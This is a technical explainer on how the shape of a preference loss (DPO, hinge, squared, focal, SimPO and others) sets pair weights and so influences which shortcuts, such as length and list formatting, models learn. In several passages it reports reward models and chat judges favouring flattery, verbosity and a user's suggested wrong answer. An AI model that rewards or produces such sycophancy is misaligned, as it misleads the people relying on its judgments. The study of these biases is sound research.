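# How the Shape of a Preference Loss Affects Which Shortcuts a Model Learns

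## Preference pairs, margins and shortcuts

Preference training is a stage of language model development in which a model learns from comparisons between responses. A person, or another model used in place of one, compares two responses to the same prompt and labels the better one "chosen" and the other "rejected". The prompt and its two responses form a preference pair. Developers train on many thousands of these pairs, hoping the model learns the qualities the annotators were judging, such as correctness or helpfulness.

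A loss function determines how strongly each preference pair changes the model. Once the model ranks a pair correctly by a wide margin, some loss functions have less and less effect, and others stop changing the model on that pair altogether. Models trained on preferences also tend to acquire unintended habits, the best known being long-windedness. The choice of loss may affect these habits, because a loss that stops using some pairs changes which pairs the model keeps learning from, and that could weaken the habits or strengthen them.

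### From comparisons to a margin

Most preference losses start from the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons with the same form as the Elo ratings of chess players. It gives each response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), and it makes the probability that one response beats another depend on the difference between their scores:

p(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

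A difference of 0 means a 50% chance, a difference of 2 means 88%, and a difference of 4 means 98%. Adding the same amount to both scores does not change the probability. The model is a simplification. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that real preferences are sometimes circular, and that annotators disagree in ways a single score cannot represent.

A reward model is a network, usually a language model with an extra output layer, that produces this score. The margin m is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. Training the reward model makes the observed labels as probable as possible by minimising −log σ(m) over all pairs. In classic reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second stage trains the language model to produce responses with high scores. A penalty with strength β keeps the language model close to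 a reference model, normally the one it started from.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, merges the two stages. The starting point is that the second stage has an exact solution. For a given score r, the best language model π is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where π_ref is the reference model and Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the score gives

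r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because it sums over every possible response. But it is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels from the margin. What remains, β log(π/π_ref), is the implicit reward: a response scores highly if the model now finds it more probable than the reference model did. With y_c for the chosen response and y_r for the rejected one, the DPO margin is

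m = β log(π(y_c|x)/π_ref(y_c|x)) − β log(π(y_r|x)/π_ref(y_r|x)),

and the loss is again −log σ(m). No separate reward model is necessary.

### What one pair does to the model

The gradient of this loss takes three steps, which Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of a course on post-training, sets out in full. By the chain rule, the gradient is the slope of the loss at m times the gradient of m. The slope of −log σ(m) is −(1 − σ(m)), which equals −σ(−m). And since the reference model stays frozen, its terms drop out of the gradient of m. The result for one pair is

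∇loss = −σ(−m) · β[∇log π(y_c|x) − ∇log π(y_r|x)].

The bracket gives the direction that makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. The factor σ(−m) is the pair weight, which sets how far the model moves in that direction. At the start of DPO the model and the reference are usually identical, so every margin is 0 and every pair has a weight of 0.5. A misranked pair with a margin of −2 has a weight of 0.88, while a separated pair with a margin of 4 has a weight of 0.018, about a fiftieth as much. The weight keeps shrinking as the margin grows but never reaches zero. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version of the method without this weight can make the language model degenerate.

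The derivation of the direction did not use the logistic form of the loss, so another function of the margin would change the slope but keep the bracketed term the same. For a given pair and a given state of the model, the shape of the loss therefore affects only the weight, not the direction. Raheja and Pochhi write several well-known methods as different functions of one DPO margin, including a hinge loss whose slope is exactly zero above a threshold.

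The shape of the loss can affect what a model learns as well as how fast it learns, because an actual training step adds up the gradients from many pairs. If two pairs push the model in conflicting directions, their relative weights determine which way the sum points, and the resulting step changes the model and all the margins. So a loss with no term for length or flattery can still influence what a model learns through the weights it gives to pairs that disagree about those features.

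### Shortcuts, and pairs for and against them

The word "shortcut" comes from work on image classifiers. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to distinguish stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and moons were in the other two corners. The network learned to classify by location, the shortcut, instead of shape, the intended feature. It did no better than guessing once the stars and moons appeared elsewhere. Both features predicted the training labels, so the network had no way to learn from the data which one was intended.

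In preference training, the intended feature is the property that annotators mean to reward, and a shortcut is another feature that predicts their choices. Length is the standard example of a shortcut. Two pairs built from sample answers in Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, show how length can agree or conflict with the intended feature. Both pairs answer a question about the health benefits of regular exercise.

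- **Shortcut-agreeing pair.** One response links exercise to less visceral fat, and through that to lower inflammation and diabetes risk, and goes on to explain the mechanism. The other is a dozen words of generalities about weight, health and well-being. Suppose the annotator chooses the specific answer. It is also the longer one, so length points to the chosen response.
- **Shortcut-opposing pair.** One response names three benefits (a healthier heart, stronger muscles, less stress) in ten words. The other takes about forty words to make much the same three points, with phrases like "muscular fortification". Suppose the annotator chooses the short answer. Now length points to the rejected response.

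A model that scores answers by quality gets both pairs right, while one that scores them by length gets only the first right. In training, the first pair pushes the model toward specific answers and, as a side effect, toward long ones. The second pair counteracts that side effect. How much the model relies on length depends partly on how many pairs of each kind there are and how they are weighted. A loss that stops pushing on separated pairs therefore discourages the shortcut if most of the pairs it drops are shortcut-agreeing, and encourages it if most are shortcut-opposing.

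In real preference data, the chosen responses can be only slightly longer than the rejected ones. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, measured the difference in two standard datasets. In Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogues, the chosen responses average 79.6 tokens (word pieces) and the rejected ones 75.7. In a set of Reddit summaries, the averages are 37.9 and 35.2. Yet the DPO models they trained on these data wrote answers about twice as long on average, well outside the range of lengths in the data. Park and colleagues attribute this to the model extrapolating beyond its training examples, so the weighting of pairs is at most one of several causes of long answers.

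### Why length is a difficult case

Unlike a shape's location, which is irrelevant to whether it is a star, an answer's length is some evidence of its quality. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), the study that did most to establish length as a problem in RLHF, concedes that length "may be a legitimate feature to optimize for", because longer answers can be more informative. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested this with pairs in which the shorter response was a truncated version of the longer one. All five language models acting as judges correctly preferred the complete version, with accuracies from 0.88 to 1.00.

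*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) requires only that length make no difference when the correctness of the answer is held fixed, which is a better target than a model with no preference for length at all. This works for grade-school mathematics, where a researcher can pad a correct solution without changing its answer. For an open-ended question, it is much harder to say which part of a longer answer is padding.

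Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, stress that many different scoring functions explain the same preference comparisons equally well, so a spurious feature can be indistinguishable from a relevant one no matter how much data there is. For example, Singhal and colleagues tried to remove the effect of length by balancing a question-answering dataset so that longer and shorter responses won equally often at each size of length difference. The correlation between reward and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. The original model may have learned little except length, or length may have carried real information about quality, and these results fit both explanations.

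A drop in answer length counts in favour of a loss shape only if answer quality does not fall.

### How common shortcuts are in recent reward models

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, four of them at or near the top of a public leaderboard, on mathematics problems with a short correct solution, a padded correct solution and a wrong one. All five showed a statistically significant length bias, but not all in the same direction. The oldest model showed the familiar preference for padding. Several newer ones penalised it, and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a verbose right one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for verbosity and had apparently overcorrected. In a model like that the shortcut is brevity, so it picks the right response in pairs where the better one is shorter and the wrong response in pairs where the better one is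 longer.

Other shortcuts have been more persistent. When a user's message suggested a wrong answer, the five models favored that answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Fein and colleagues counted only questions that each model got right without the suggestion. The models also gave lower scores to correct answers that expressed some doubt.

Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time and recorded how often preference models chose the exaggerated version. The rate was 60.1% for verbosity and 89.5% for list formatting. People liked the lists too, and the reward models' choices on lists were close to theirs, so a high rate is not always an error. But across all five features, the models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time, most often over jargon and vagueness. Reward models favoured flattery about as often as people did, while general-purpose chat models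 acting as judges chose the flattering answer roughly 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

The training data is part of the cause. When only one of the two responses used list formatting, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. Most of these pairs therefore favor the shortcut, but about a third oppose it, so the weight given to each pair could matter.

These features also interact. When Lamparth and colleagues added a length penalty to the reinforcement learning of a small model, its answers got shorter, as intended, but they also became overconfident, and accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell. Researchers who measured only length could have counted this as a success.

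### Raw and length-controlled win rates

Many comparisons of preference losses report results on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 instructions. For each instruction, GPT-4 Turbo compares the model's answer with a baseline answer, also from GPT-4 Turbo, and outputs a probability that the model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the raw win rate, which is easy to inflate by prompting for more detail. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, found that the baseline model scored 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

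Their remedy is a regression. They predict the judge's preference from the sum of a term for the model, a term for the difficulty of the instruction and a term for the difference in length:

P(model wins) = σ(model term + instruction term + φ · tanh(length difference / its standard deviation)),

where φ is a coefficient fitted separately for each model. Setting the length difference to zero and averaging over the instructions gives the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how the model would do if its answers were as long as the baseline's. The range between the concise and the detailed prompt shrinks to 41.9–51.6%, and the benchmark's rank correlation with human votes on the Chatbot Arena website rises from 0.94 to 0.98.

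Papers often give both rates. The leaderboard in Dubois and colleagues shows how well the gap between the two rates measures verbosity.

| Model | Average answer length | Raw win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (baseline) | 2,049 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0 | 40.4 |
| Contextual-KTO-Mistral-PairRM | 2,521 | 33.2 | 29.7 |
| Guanaco-13B | 1,774 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
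| Guanaco-7B | 1,364 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

In the second and third rows, the model with short answers gains from the correction and the one with long answers loses, as expected. The last two rows do not fit this pattern. Guanaco-13B loses even though its answers are shorter than the baseline's, and Guanaco-7B's win rate does not change even though its answers are about as short as those of Claude 3 Opus. At very low win rates there is little room for a gap, and the fitted coefficient reflects how the judge's verdicts on that model happen to vary with length. The formula also divides length differences by their spread and flattens the large ones, so the gap does not grow in proportion to length.

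The gap between the raw and controlled rates also depends on how long the model's answers are relative to the baseline's. A training method could make a model's answers 50% longer, but if they were still shorter than GPT-4 Turbo's, the raw rate would still be below the controlled one. It is more useful to compare two losses on the same model and data. If one loss gives a higher raw rate relative to the controlled rate, its answers are probably longer. Average answer length, where a paper reports it, is more direct evidence. The controlled rate also doesn't correct for lists or flattery, and it treats everything a longer answer gains from its length as bias, including what it gains by being more complete.

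## How each loss divides the gradient among pairs

If a preference loss is a function f of the margin m, the pair weight is −f′(m). A positive weight widens the margin, a zero weight leaves the pair out of the training step, and a negative weight narrows the margin.

*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) allows any f that slopes downward at m = 0, so that training raises the margin of a pair that has none. Predicting which of two responses an annotator chose is a two-way classification problem, so a loss that works for classifiers can replace the logistic loss in DPO. The resulting family includes the existing methods DPO (logistic loss), SLiC (hinge loss) and IPO (squared loss).

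### Fading, stopping and reversing losses

The logistic loss has the weight σ(−m), which fades without ever reaching zero.

The hinge loss is f(m) = max(0, 1 − m). Its slope is −1 below the threshold of m = 1, so pairs at m = −2 and m = 0.9 both have a weight of 1. Above the threshold, the weight is 0. At the threshold, the graph has a corner, so the slope used in software is set by convention.

The squared loss is f(m) = (m − 1)², with weight 2(1 − m). The weight is 6 at m = −2, 2 at m = 0, 0 at the target of m = 1, and −4 at m = 3. Training therefore pushes a pair at m = 3 down toward the target twice as hard as it pushes a pair at m = 0 up.

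Tang and colleagues sort losses by what happens at large positive margins. Under the logistic loss and some others, the margin keeps growing with an ever smaller gradient, while under the hinge and squared losses it stops growing or comes back down. They were concerned about drift from the reference model, because a huge margin means the model gives some response far more or far less probability than the reference did. In their example, the first of three responses always beats the other two, and the second always beats the third. The logistic loss keeps raising the first response's probability toward 1, while the hinge and squared losses limit that increase.

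Stopping and reversing losses affect shortcuts differently. When a model has separated a shortcut-agreeing pair mostly by length, the pair still contributes a small gradient under a fading loss and none under a stopping loss. Under a reversing loss, the pair's gradient changes sign, which makes the longer response less probable relative to the shorter one. This counteracts both the shortcut and whatever the model had learned from the pair about quality.

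Comparing the squared loss with the truncated quadratic loss, max(0, 1 − m)², can isolate the effect of the reversal. The two losses are the same below the target, but the truncated loss is flat above it. In *ξ-DPO*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose an intermediate option, a squared loss that pulls pairs back from beyond the target only weakly. They set the target using the model's margins before training. For data with small gaps between responses, they suggest the 90th to 95th percentile, so only 5% to 10% of pairs start past the target.

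The same name can refer to different margins in different papers. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) lists SLiC as a hinge on raw log probabilities, with no reference model, plus a term that makes the chosen response more probable. Tang and colleagues apply the hinge to the DPO margin and omit the extra term. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) also uses the DPO margin. IPO causes less confusion because its original form, (ρ − 1/(2τ))² with ρ = m/β, differs from (m − 1)² only by a constant factor when β = 2τ.

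### Fixed margins and label smoothing

SimPO subtracts a fixed target γ from the margin before applying the logistic loss, so f(m) = −log σ(m − γ). The weight becomes σ(γ − m), which is the logistic curve moved γ to the right. Meng and colleagues recommend a γ between 0.5 and 1.5. With γ = 1, a pair at m = 3 has a weight of 0.12 instead of 0.05, while the weight of a pair at m = −2 rises only from 0.88 to 0.95, because it was already close to the maximum of 1. A fixed margin therefore gives separated pairs a larger share of the gradient.

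SimPO keeps pushing on a pair after its margin reaches the target. The weight at the target is still 0.5, and it fades gradually as the margin grows further. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) writes out the derivative that gives this weight, but describes the push as lasting until the margin reaches the target. SimPO also drops the reference model and computes the margin from the average log probability per token, so comparing DPO with SimPO tests more than the shape of the loss.

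The target can also vary between pairs. *Mind the Gap* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) makes it proportional to how much the two responses differ in meaning. A pair of near-paraphrases then loses weight as it would in DPO, while a pair of very different responses keeps its weight for longer.

Label smoothing starts from the assumption that each label is wrong with a small probability ε. The probability of the observed label is then (1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m). Conservative DPO, which *Inducing Robustness in a 2 Dimensional Direct Preference Optimization Paradigm* (2025) derives from this model, replaces the logarithm of that average with the average of the logarithms:

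f(m) = −(1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m).

With label smoothing, the weight is (1 − ε)σ(−m) − εσ(m) = σ(−m) − ε. This is the logistic curve lowered by ε, so the weight turns negative once m passes ln((1 − ε)/ε), or about 2.2 when ε = 0.1. Label smoothing is therefore a reversing loss, but a mild one, because the negative weight never exceeds ε in size. The reversal occurs because the loss averages the logarithms of the two probabilities. If it took the logarithm of their average instead, the weight would be positive at every margin and approach zero at large positive and negative margins.

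*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) makes the same assumption about wrong labels but treats separated pairs in the opposite way. Its loss cancels the average effect of the flipped labels, which gives each pair a weight of σ(−m) + ε/(1 − 2ε). With ε = 0.1, the second term adds 0.125 to every pair's weight. A pair at m = 3 gets 0.17, more than three times its logistic weight, and no pair's weight falls below 0.125. So the label "robust to label noise" does not indicate how a loss treats the pairs a model already ranks well.

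### Focal loss and a reward model that uses it

Focal loss comes from object detection in images. It multiplies the logistic loss by a factor that shrinks as the model's confidence in the label grows. With p = σ(m), the probability the model gives to the observed label, f(m) = −(1 − p)^γ log p. This γ is an exponent and has nothing to do with SimPO's target. The product rule gives the weight

(1 − p)^γ · [(1 − p) − γ p ln p].

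The second term in the bracket appears because raising p lowers the loss through both the factor and the logarithm. At large margins the weight is close to (1 + γ)e^(−(1+γ)m), compared with e^(−m) for the logistic loss. With γ = 2, a pair at m = −2 has about 3,400 times the weight of a pair at m = 3, compared with 19 times under the logistic loss. Focal loss is strictly a fading loss because its weight never reaches zero, but in practice the weight at large margins is close to zero.

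Developers have used this idea in a production reward model. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024), on a family of open language models, describes a reward model trained on up to 2.4 million preference pairs with a "focal ranking loss". The stated purpose was to keep the model from overfitting to the many easy pairs. Its factor is

(1 − 2·max(0, p − ½))^γ, with γ = 2.

For a misranked pair, p is below ½ and the factor equals 1, so the loss is the ordinary logistic loss. For a correctly ranked pair, the factor equals 4(1 − p)², so the weight is four times that of focal loss.

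The factor has a side effect that its stated purpose would not suggest, which is that pairs the model has only just ranked correctly get the largest weight, more than any misranked pair. The factor starts to shrink at m = 0, so the weight jumps from 0.50 just below zero to 1.19 just above it. Pairs receive less weight than they would under the logistic loss only when their margin is above about 0.8. From there the weight drops quickly, to 0.21 at m = 1 and 0.001 at m = 3. A separate penalty keeps each score between −5 and 5, which caps every margin at 10.

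Other developers have stayed with the logistic loss. In the *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024), each problem has six responses, and the loss is averaged over all pairs of one positive and one negative response. Each pair therefore has a weight of 1/5 if the problem has one positive response, and 1/9 if it has three. This weight does not depend on the margin, and it multiplies the weight that the logistic loss gives the pair.

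### FocalPO and the position of its peak

Despite its name, FocalPO works in the opposite direction from focal loss. Focal loss lowers the weight of separated pairs, whereas FocalPO lowers the weight of misranked ones. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FocalPO*, first tried a factor of (1 − p)^(−γ), which often made the gradient undefined in training, and settled on p^γ. The loss is f(m) = −p^γ log p, and its weight is

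p^γ · (1 − p) · (1 + γ ln p).

At the setting Liu and colleagues use, γ = 0.05, the weight peaks at about 0.71 near m = −2.25, among pairs that the model clearly misranks. They describe the weight as a bell-shaped curve that is highest for pairs with margins near zero. The curve does fall on both sides of its peak, but the weight at m = 0 is only 0.47. It falls slowly as the margin becomes more negative, and is still 0.58 at m = −5. Moving the peak to zero would take a γ of about 0.42, more than eight times their value.

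Mohri and Zhong apply generalized cross-entropy, a classifier loss designed for noisy labels, to pairs and write it as (1 − p^q)/q. Its weight is p^q(1 − p), which peaks exactly at m = ln q. When γ is small, 1 + γ ln p is close to p^γ, so FocalPO with γ = 0.05 is almost the same loss as generalized cross-entropy with q = 0.1, whose weight peaks at m = ln 0.1, or about −2.3.

FocalPO still shifts the balance in the intended direction, but only slightly. A pair at m = −2 has 2.7 times the weight of a pair at m = 1, compared with 3.3 times in DPO. Separated pairs gain only in relative terms, since their absolute weight is slightly lower than in DPO.

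The table gives the weight of each loss at four margins, with p = σ(m). An arrow marks a jump at that margin.

| Loss | Pair weight | m = −2 | m = 0 | m = 1 | m = 3 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | σ(−m) | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.05 | Fading |
| SimPO's fixed margin, γ = 1 | σ(1 − m) | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.12 | Fading |
| FocalPO, γ = 0.05 | p^γ(1 − p)(1 + γ ln p) | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.05 | Fading |
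| Focal, γ = 2 | (1 − p)²[(1 − p) − 2p ln p] | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.0003 | Fading, close to stopping |
| InternLM2's focal ranking loss | logistic below 0, four times focal above | 0.88 | 0.50 → 1.19 | 0.21 | 0.001 | Fading, close to stopping |
| Hinge, threshold 1 | 1 below the threshold, 0 above | 1 | 1 | 1 → 0 | 0 | Stopping |
| Truncated quadratic | 2·max(0, 1 − m) | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | Stopping |
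| Squared, target 1 | 2(1 − m) | 6 | 2 | 0 | −4 | Reversing |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | σ(−m) − 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.17 | −0.05 | Reversing |
| Robust DPO, ε = 0.1 | σ(−m) + 0.125 | 1.01 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.17 | Never fades to zero |

### Two meanings of "truncated"

The truncated quadratic loss is flat for separated pairs, so they contribute no gradient. The truncated loss in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (2018) is instead constant when the model gives the label a probability below some threshold, on the theory that such a label is probably wrong. On preference pairs, it would remove the gradient from badly misranked ones and keep it for separated ones. Two papers could therefore both report that "truncation" helped after testing opposite interventions.

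The word "tail" has the same problem. In Tang and colleagues' analysis, the tail is at large positive margins, but the "heavy-tailed" losses that Mohri and Zhong recommend rise steeply at negative margins. One example is the cubic hinge, max(0, 1 − m)³. It is heavy-tailed in their sense because its weight reaches 27 at m = −2, but it is also a stopping loss because its weight is zero above m = 1.

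The weight of a convex loss never rises as the margin grows, so a loss that gives less weight to badly misranked pairs than to mildly misranked ones cannot be convex. Two examples are FocalPO and Hölder-DPO, which comes from *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) and makes the influence of a mislabelled pair approach zero as the model disagrees more strongly with the label. Tang and colleagues list the Savage loss σ(−m)² among their convex examples, but it is not convex, because its weight peaks at m = −0.69 and falls on either side.

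### How β moves the point of saturation

The DPO margin includes the factor β, so m = βρ, where ρ is the margin before scaling, and a threshold at m = 1 corresponds to ρ = 1/β. With β = 0.1, the hinge loss stops updating on a pair at ρ = 10, when the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one have grown about 22,000-fold. With β = 0.01, which Liu and colleagues used for one of their models, it would stop at ρ = 100. If training ends before many pairs reach the threshold, the hinge loss gives nearly every pair the same weight throughout training.

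β affects the logistic loss in a similar way. Measured against ρ, the weight is βσ(−βρ). Fan and colleagues, who study β in SimPO, point out that at a gap of 0.5 the gradient is already close to zero when β = 10 but not when β = 5. The formula gives 0.07 and 0.38. They conclude that β acts as a filter on separated pairs as well as a scale. The dividing line is not at zero, though: a small increase in β strengthens the push on every pair with a margin below about 1.28 and weakens it only above that.

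As support, Fan and colleagues cite results from β-DPO, an earlier method. When β rose from 0.1 to 0.5, the win rate fell from 43% to 33% on data with small gaps between responses and rose from 7% to 31% on data with large gaps. They attribute this to a large β suppressing pairs that are already well separated and putting more weight on misranked ones. But β also controls how far the model moves from the reference, so these results don't establish that filtering caused the change.

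*SP^2DPO* (2026) gives each pair its own β and proves that multiplying each pair's loss by a fixed constant under a shared β cannot reproduce the result. A multiplier can match a pair's weight at ρ = 0, but the weights differ at other margins because a larger β makes the weight fall sooner as the margin grows. Misranked pairs still have the highest weights, so the paper's description of a large β as concentrating the gradient near zero margin holds only relative to pairs already ranked correctly by a wide margin.

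Comparing two losses at the same β can therefore amount to comparing where each one saturates. Tang and colleagues argue that the logistic loss needs a higher β than the hinge or squared loss to keep the model equally close to the reference.

### Why different losses begin alike

Because DPO margins normally all start at zero, every pair starts with the same weight, −f′(0). This is 0.5 for the logistic loss, 1 for the hinge and 2 for the squared loss. The first gradient therefore points in the same direction under all three losses and differs only in length. Dividing each loss by the size of its slope at zero makes the first step identical.

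The losses diverge only as the margins spread out. Tang and colleagues expand f around zero, and in terms of the weight their expansion is

−f′(m) ≈ −f′(0) − f″(0)·m.

The ratio f″(0)/|f′(0)| measures how fast a pair loses weight as it begins to separate, relative to its starting weight. It is 0.5 for the logistic loss, 1 for the squared loss and 0 for the hinge. At a margin of 0.5, a pair has 76% of its starting weight under the logistic loss, 50% under the squared loss and 100% under the hinge. So until pairs begin to cross the hinge's threshold, the hinge loss gives better-separated pairs more relative weight than the logistic loss does. If a shortcut separates its pairs early, a hinge loss would at first reinforce it more than the logistic loss would, and would drop those pairs only once they crossed the threshold.

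The position of the threshold matters just as much. Cho, in *Continued musing on DPO*, analyses a hinge version of DPO that allows the reference model a separate coefficient c:

max(0, c·s₀ − β·s),

where s is the log probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one under the model, and s₀ is the same difference under the reference. When c = β, this is max(0, −m), a hinge with its threshold at zero instead of 1. Every pair then starts exactly at the threshold with zero loss, and the model learns almost nothing.

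The value of c determines which pairs the model learns from. At the start s = s₀, so the loss is positive only where (c − β)s₀ is positive. Training therefore begins only on pairs where the reference model assigns a higher probability to the chosen response if c is above β, or to the rejected response if c is below β. The logistic loss has a value of 0.69 and a weight of 0.5 at m = 0, so Cho's suggestion that ordinary DPO also starts with a loss near zero, and therefore learns very little, does not apply to it.

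Pairs all start with the same margin only in methods that measure margins against a reference model. SimPO has no reference model, so its margins differ between pairs from the first step, and the shape of the loss matters immediately. A reward model usually begins with a randomly initialised output layer, which makes its first margins small but not zero. Under InternLM2's loss, a pair starts with a weight of 0.50 or 1.19, depending on the random sign of its margin.

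### Why relative weights matter most

At m = −2, the squared loss gives a pair a weight of 6 and the logistic loss gives it 0.88. The optimizer can cancel a difference in overall gradient size, so the model does not necessarily learn from the pair seven times as fast under the squared loss. Most language models are trained with Adam or a close variant, such as the AdamW used for InternLM2. Adam keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient and another of its square, and it divides the first by the square root of the second. If every gradient doubles, the step stays the same. *Adam* (2014) lists this invariance among the method's advantages. Gradient clipping has a similar effect when it is active, because it shrinks any gradient above a set length down to that length.

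This rescaling does not change the relative weights within a batch. Suppose that a batch of 128 pairs has 120 with a margin of 3 and 8 with a margin of −2, and that each pair's margin gradient has about the same length. The 8 misranked pairs account for 55% of the total weight under the logistic loss, 35% with SimPO's fixed margin of 1, 99.6% under focal loss, and 100% under the hinge loss. Under the squared loss, the misranked pairs contribute 48 and the separated pairs −480, so most of the step narrows margins that are already wide.

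Adam also makes it matter more when pairs stop contributing to the gradient. With plain gradient descent, a batch in which 120 of 128 pairs no longer contribute produces a small step. Adam scales the step back up, so the 8 remaining pairs can eventually move the model about as far in one step as the whole batch did before.

Adam adjusts only gradually to a change in the gradient's overall scale. *Unit Scaling* (2023) states that Adam's updates are exactly invariant to gradient scaling only if the scaling factor stays constant throughout training and the small constant added to Adam's denominator is zero. Pair weights shrink during training, which breaks the first condition. The denominator depends on a running average of squared gradients, which often spans around a thousand steps. When many pairs stop contributing to the gradient at about the same time, the denominator stays large and the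 steps are smaller until the average catches up. In a short preference-training run, that period can cover much of the training.

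## Which pairs a model separates first, and why

The case for stopping losses depends on which pairs a model separates early, because the loss then drops those pairs. Dropping them shifts the balance against the shortcut only if shortcut-agreeing pairs are more common among them than in the dataset as a whole. A majority is not enough, because if 60% of all pairs are shortcut-agreeing and so are 60% of the dropped pairs, then 60% of the remaining pairs are too.

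### Confidence and length in early reward models

The most direct evidence dates from 2023, when Singhal and colleagues trained reward models on three datasets, starting from the seven-billion-parameter language model LLaMA-7B.

| Dataset | Pairs | Source of the labels | Longer response chosen (%) | Reward model accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (long answers to questions) | 19,600 | Human annotators | 55.7 | 61.5 |
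| Stack (answers to technical questions) | 100,000 | Upvotes | 59.6 | 70 |
| RLCD (dialogue replies) | 40,000 | Prompts that ask a model for better or worse replies | 63.1 | 80 |

The rule "longer is better" is only slightly more accurate than chance on these data, and on WebGPT the reward model beats it by only about six points.

To find out which pairs the models had learned, Singhal and colleagues used dataset cartography, a 2020 method that plots each example by the average and variance of a model's confidence in its label during training. For a reward model, the confidence is the margin. They trained for five epochs (passes through the data) and averaged each pair's margin over epochs two to five.

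Most pairs had an average margin near zero that barely changed. Singhal and colleagues then grouped the pairs by average margin and measured how often the chosen response in each group was the longer one. This share rose steadily with the margin in all three datasets. In most pairs that the model ranked correctly with high confidence, the chosen response was longer. The rejected response was usually longer in pairs with strongly negative margins, which the model confidently ranked the wrong way.

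Both findings favour a stopping loss. The pairs with the widest margins, which a stopping loss would drop, were more often shortcut-agreeing than pairs overall. The pairs the model confidently misranked, which would keep their full weight, were mostly shortcut-opposing. But few pairs were at either extreme, so a stopping loss with a threshold well above zero would have dropped only a small part of the data.

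A simple calculation helps explain why so many margins stayed small. Suppose a model could detect only which response was longer, and gave every pair a margin of a if the chosen response was longer and −a if it was shorter. With a share q of shortcut-agreeing pairs, the logistic loss is lowest when σ(a) = q, or

a = ln(q/(1 − q)).

This gives a margin of 0.23 on WebGPT and 0.54 on RLCD, both well below a threshold of 1. A real model can also detect how much longer a response is, so it can assign wider margins to pairs with large length differences if their labels are more predictable. The few pairs with wide margins may include many with large length differences.

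The study does not quite show which pairs the models separated first, because it averages margins over epochs two to five. This identifies the pairs with wide margins later in training and leaves out the first epoch, which Singhal and colleagues considered too noisy. The reward models they used elsewhere in the study trained for only one or two epochs in total. The pattern also partly restates the correlation between reward and length. If a model scored responses by length alone, the longer response would be the one labeled as preferred in every pair with an average margin above zero and in none below zero. Singhal and colleagues suspected that a small set of easy, length-biased pairs was dominating the training, and also tried removing such pairs.

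### Accuracy on agreeing and opposing pairs in newer models

No one seems to have repeated this analysis on a newer reward model. The closest evidence from 2025 and 2026 compares the accuracy of fully trained models on pairs where the shortcut favors the preferred response and pairs where it favors the rejected one.

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B with the ordinary logistic loss, on about 75,000 pairs from a widely used public dataset. They tested it on RM-Bench, which presents each response in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing every style of the correct response with every style of the incorrect one varies style while keeping the difference in correctness the same. The model was right on 87.6% of pairs when the better response had the more elaborate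 style, 70.6% when the styles matched, and 42.4% when the worse response had the more elaborate style. The last figure is below chance, so style often outweighed correctness in those pairs.

Accuracy on chat prompts fell from 90.5% to 29.9% between the first condition and the last, but accuracy on prompts that a model should refuse fell only from 99.1% to 96.9%. A refusal is easy to recognise whatever its style, which suggests that a shortcut matters less where the intended feature is also easy to detect. However, RM-Bench exaggerates differences in style on purpose, and accuracy at the end of training does not show which pairs the model learned to separate first.

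Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, divided ordinary test pairs in a similar way. In their data, from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogues, the chosen response was longer in 58% of pairs. When they trained a reward model to make its scores less dependent on length, accuracy fell on those pairs and rose on the others, as one would expect if length had been responsible for some of the model's correct rankings. They also found that the effect of length on reward is strong among short responses, flattens out among long ones and sometimes reverses slightly. A hundred extra words would therefore tend to separate two short answers more than two long ones.

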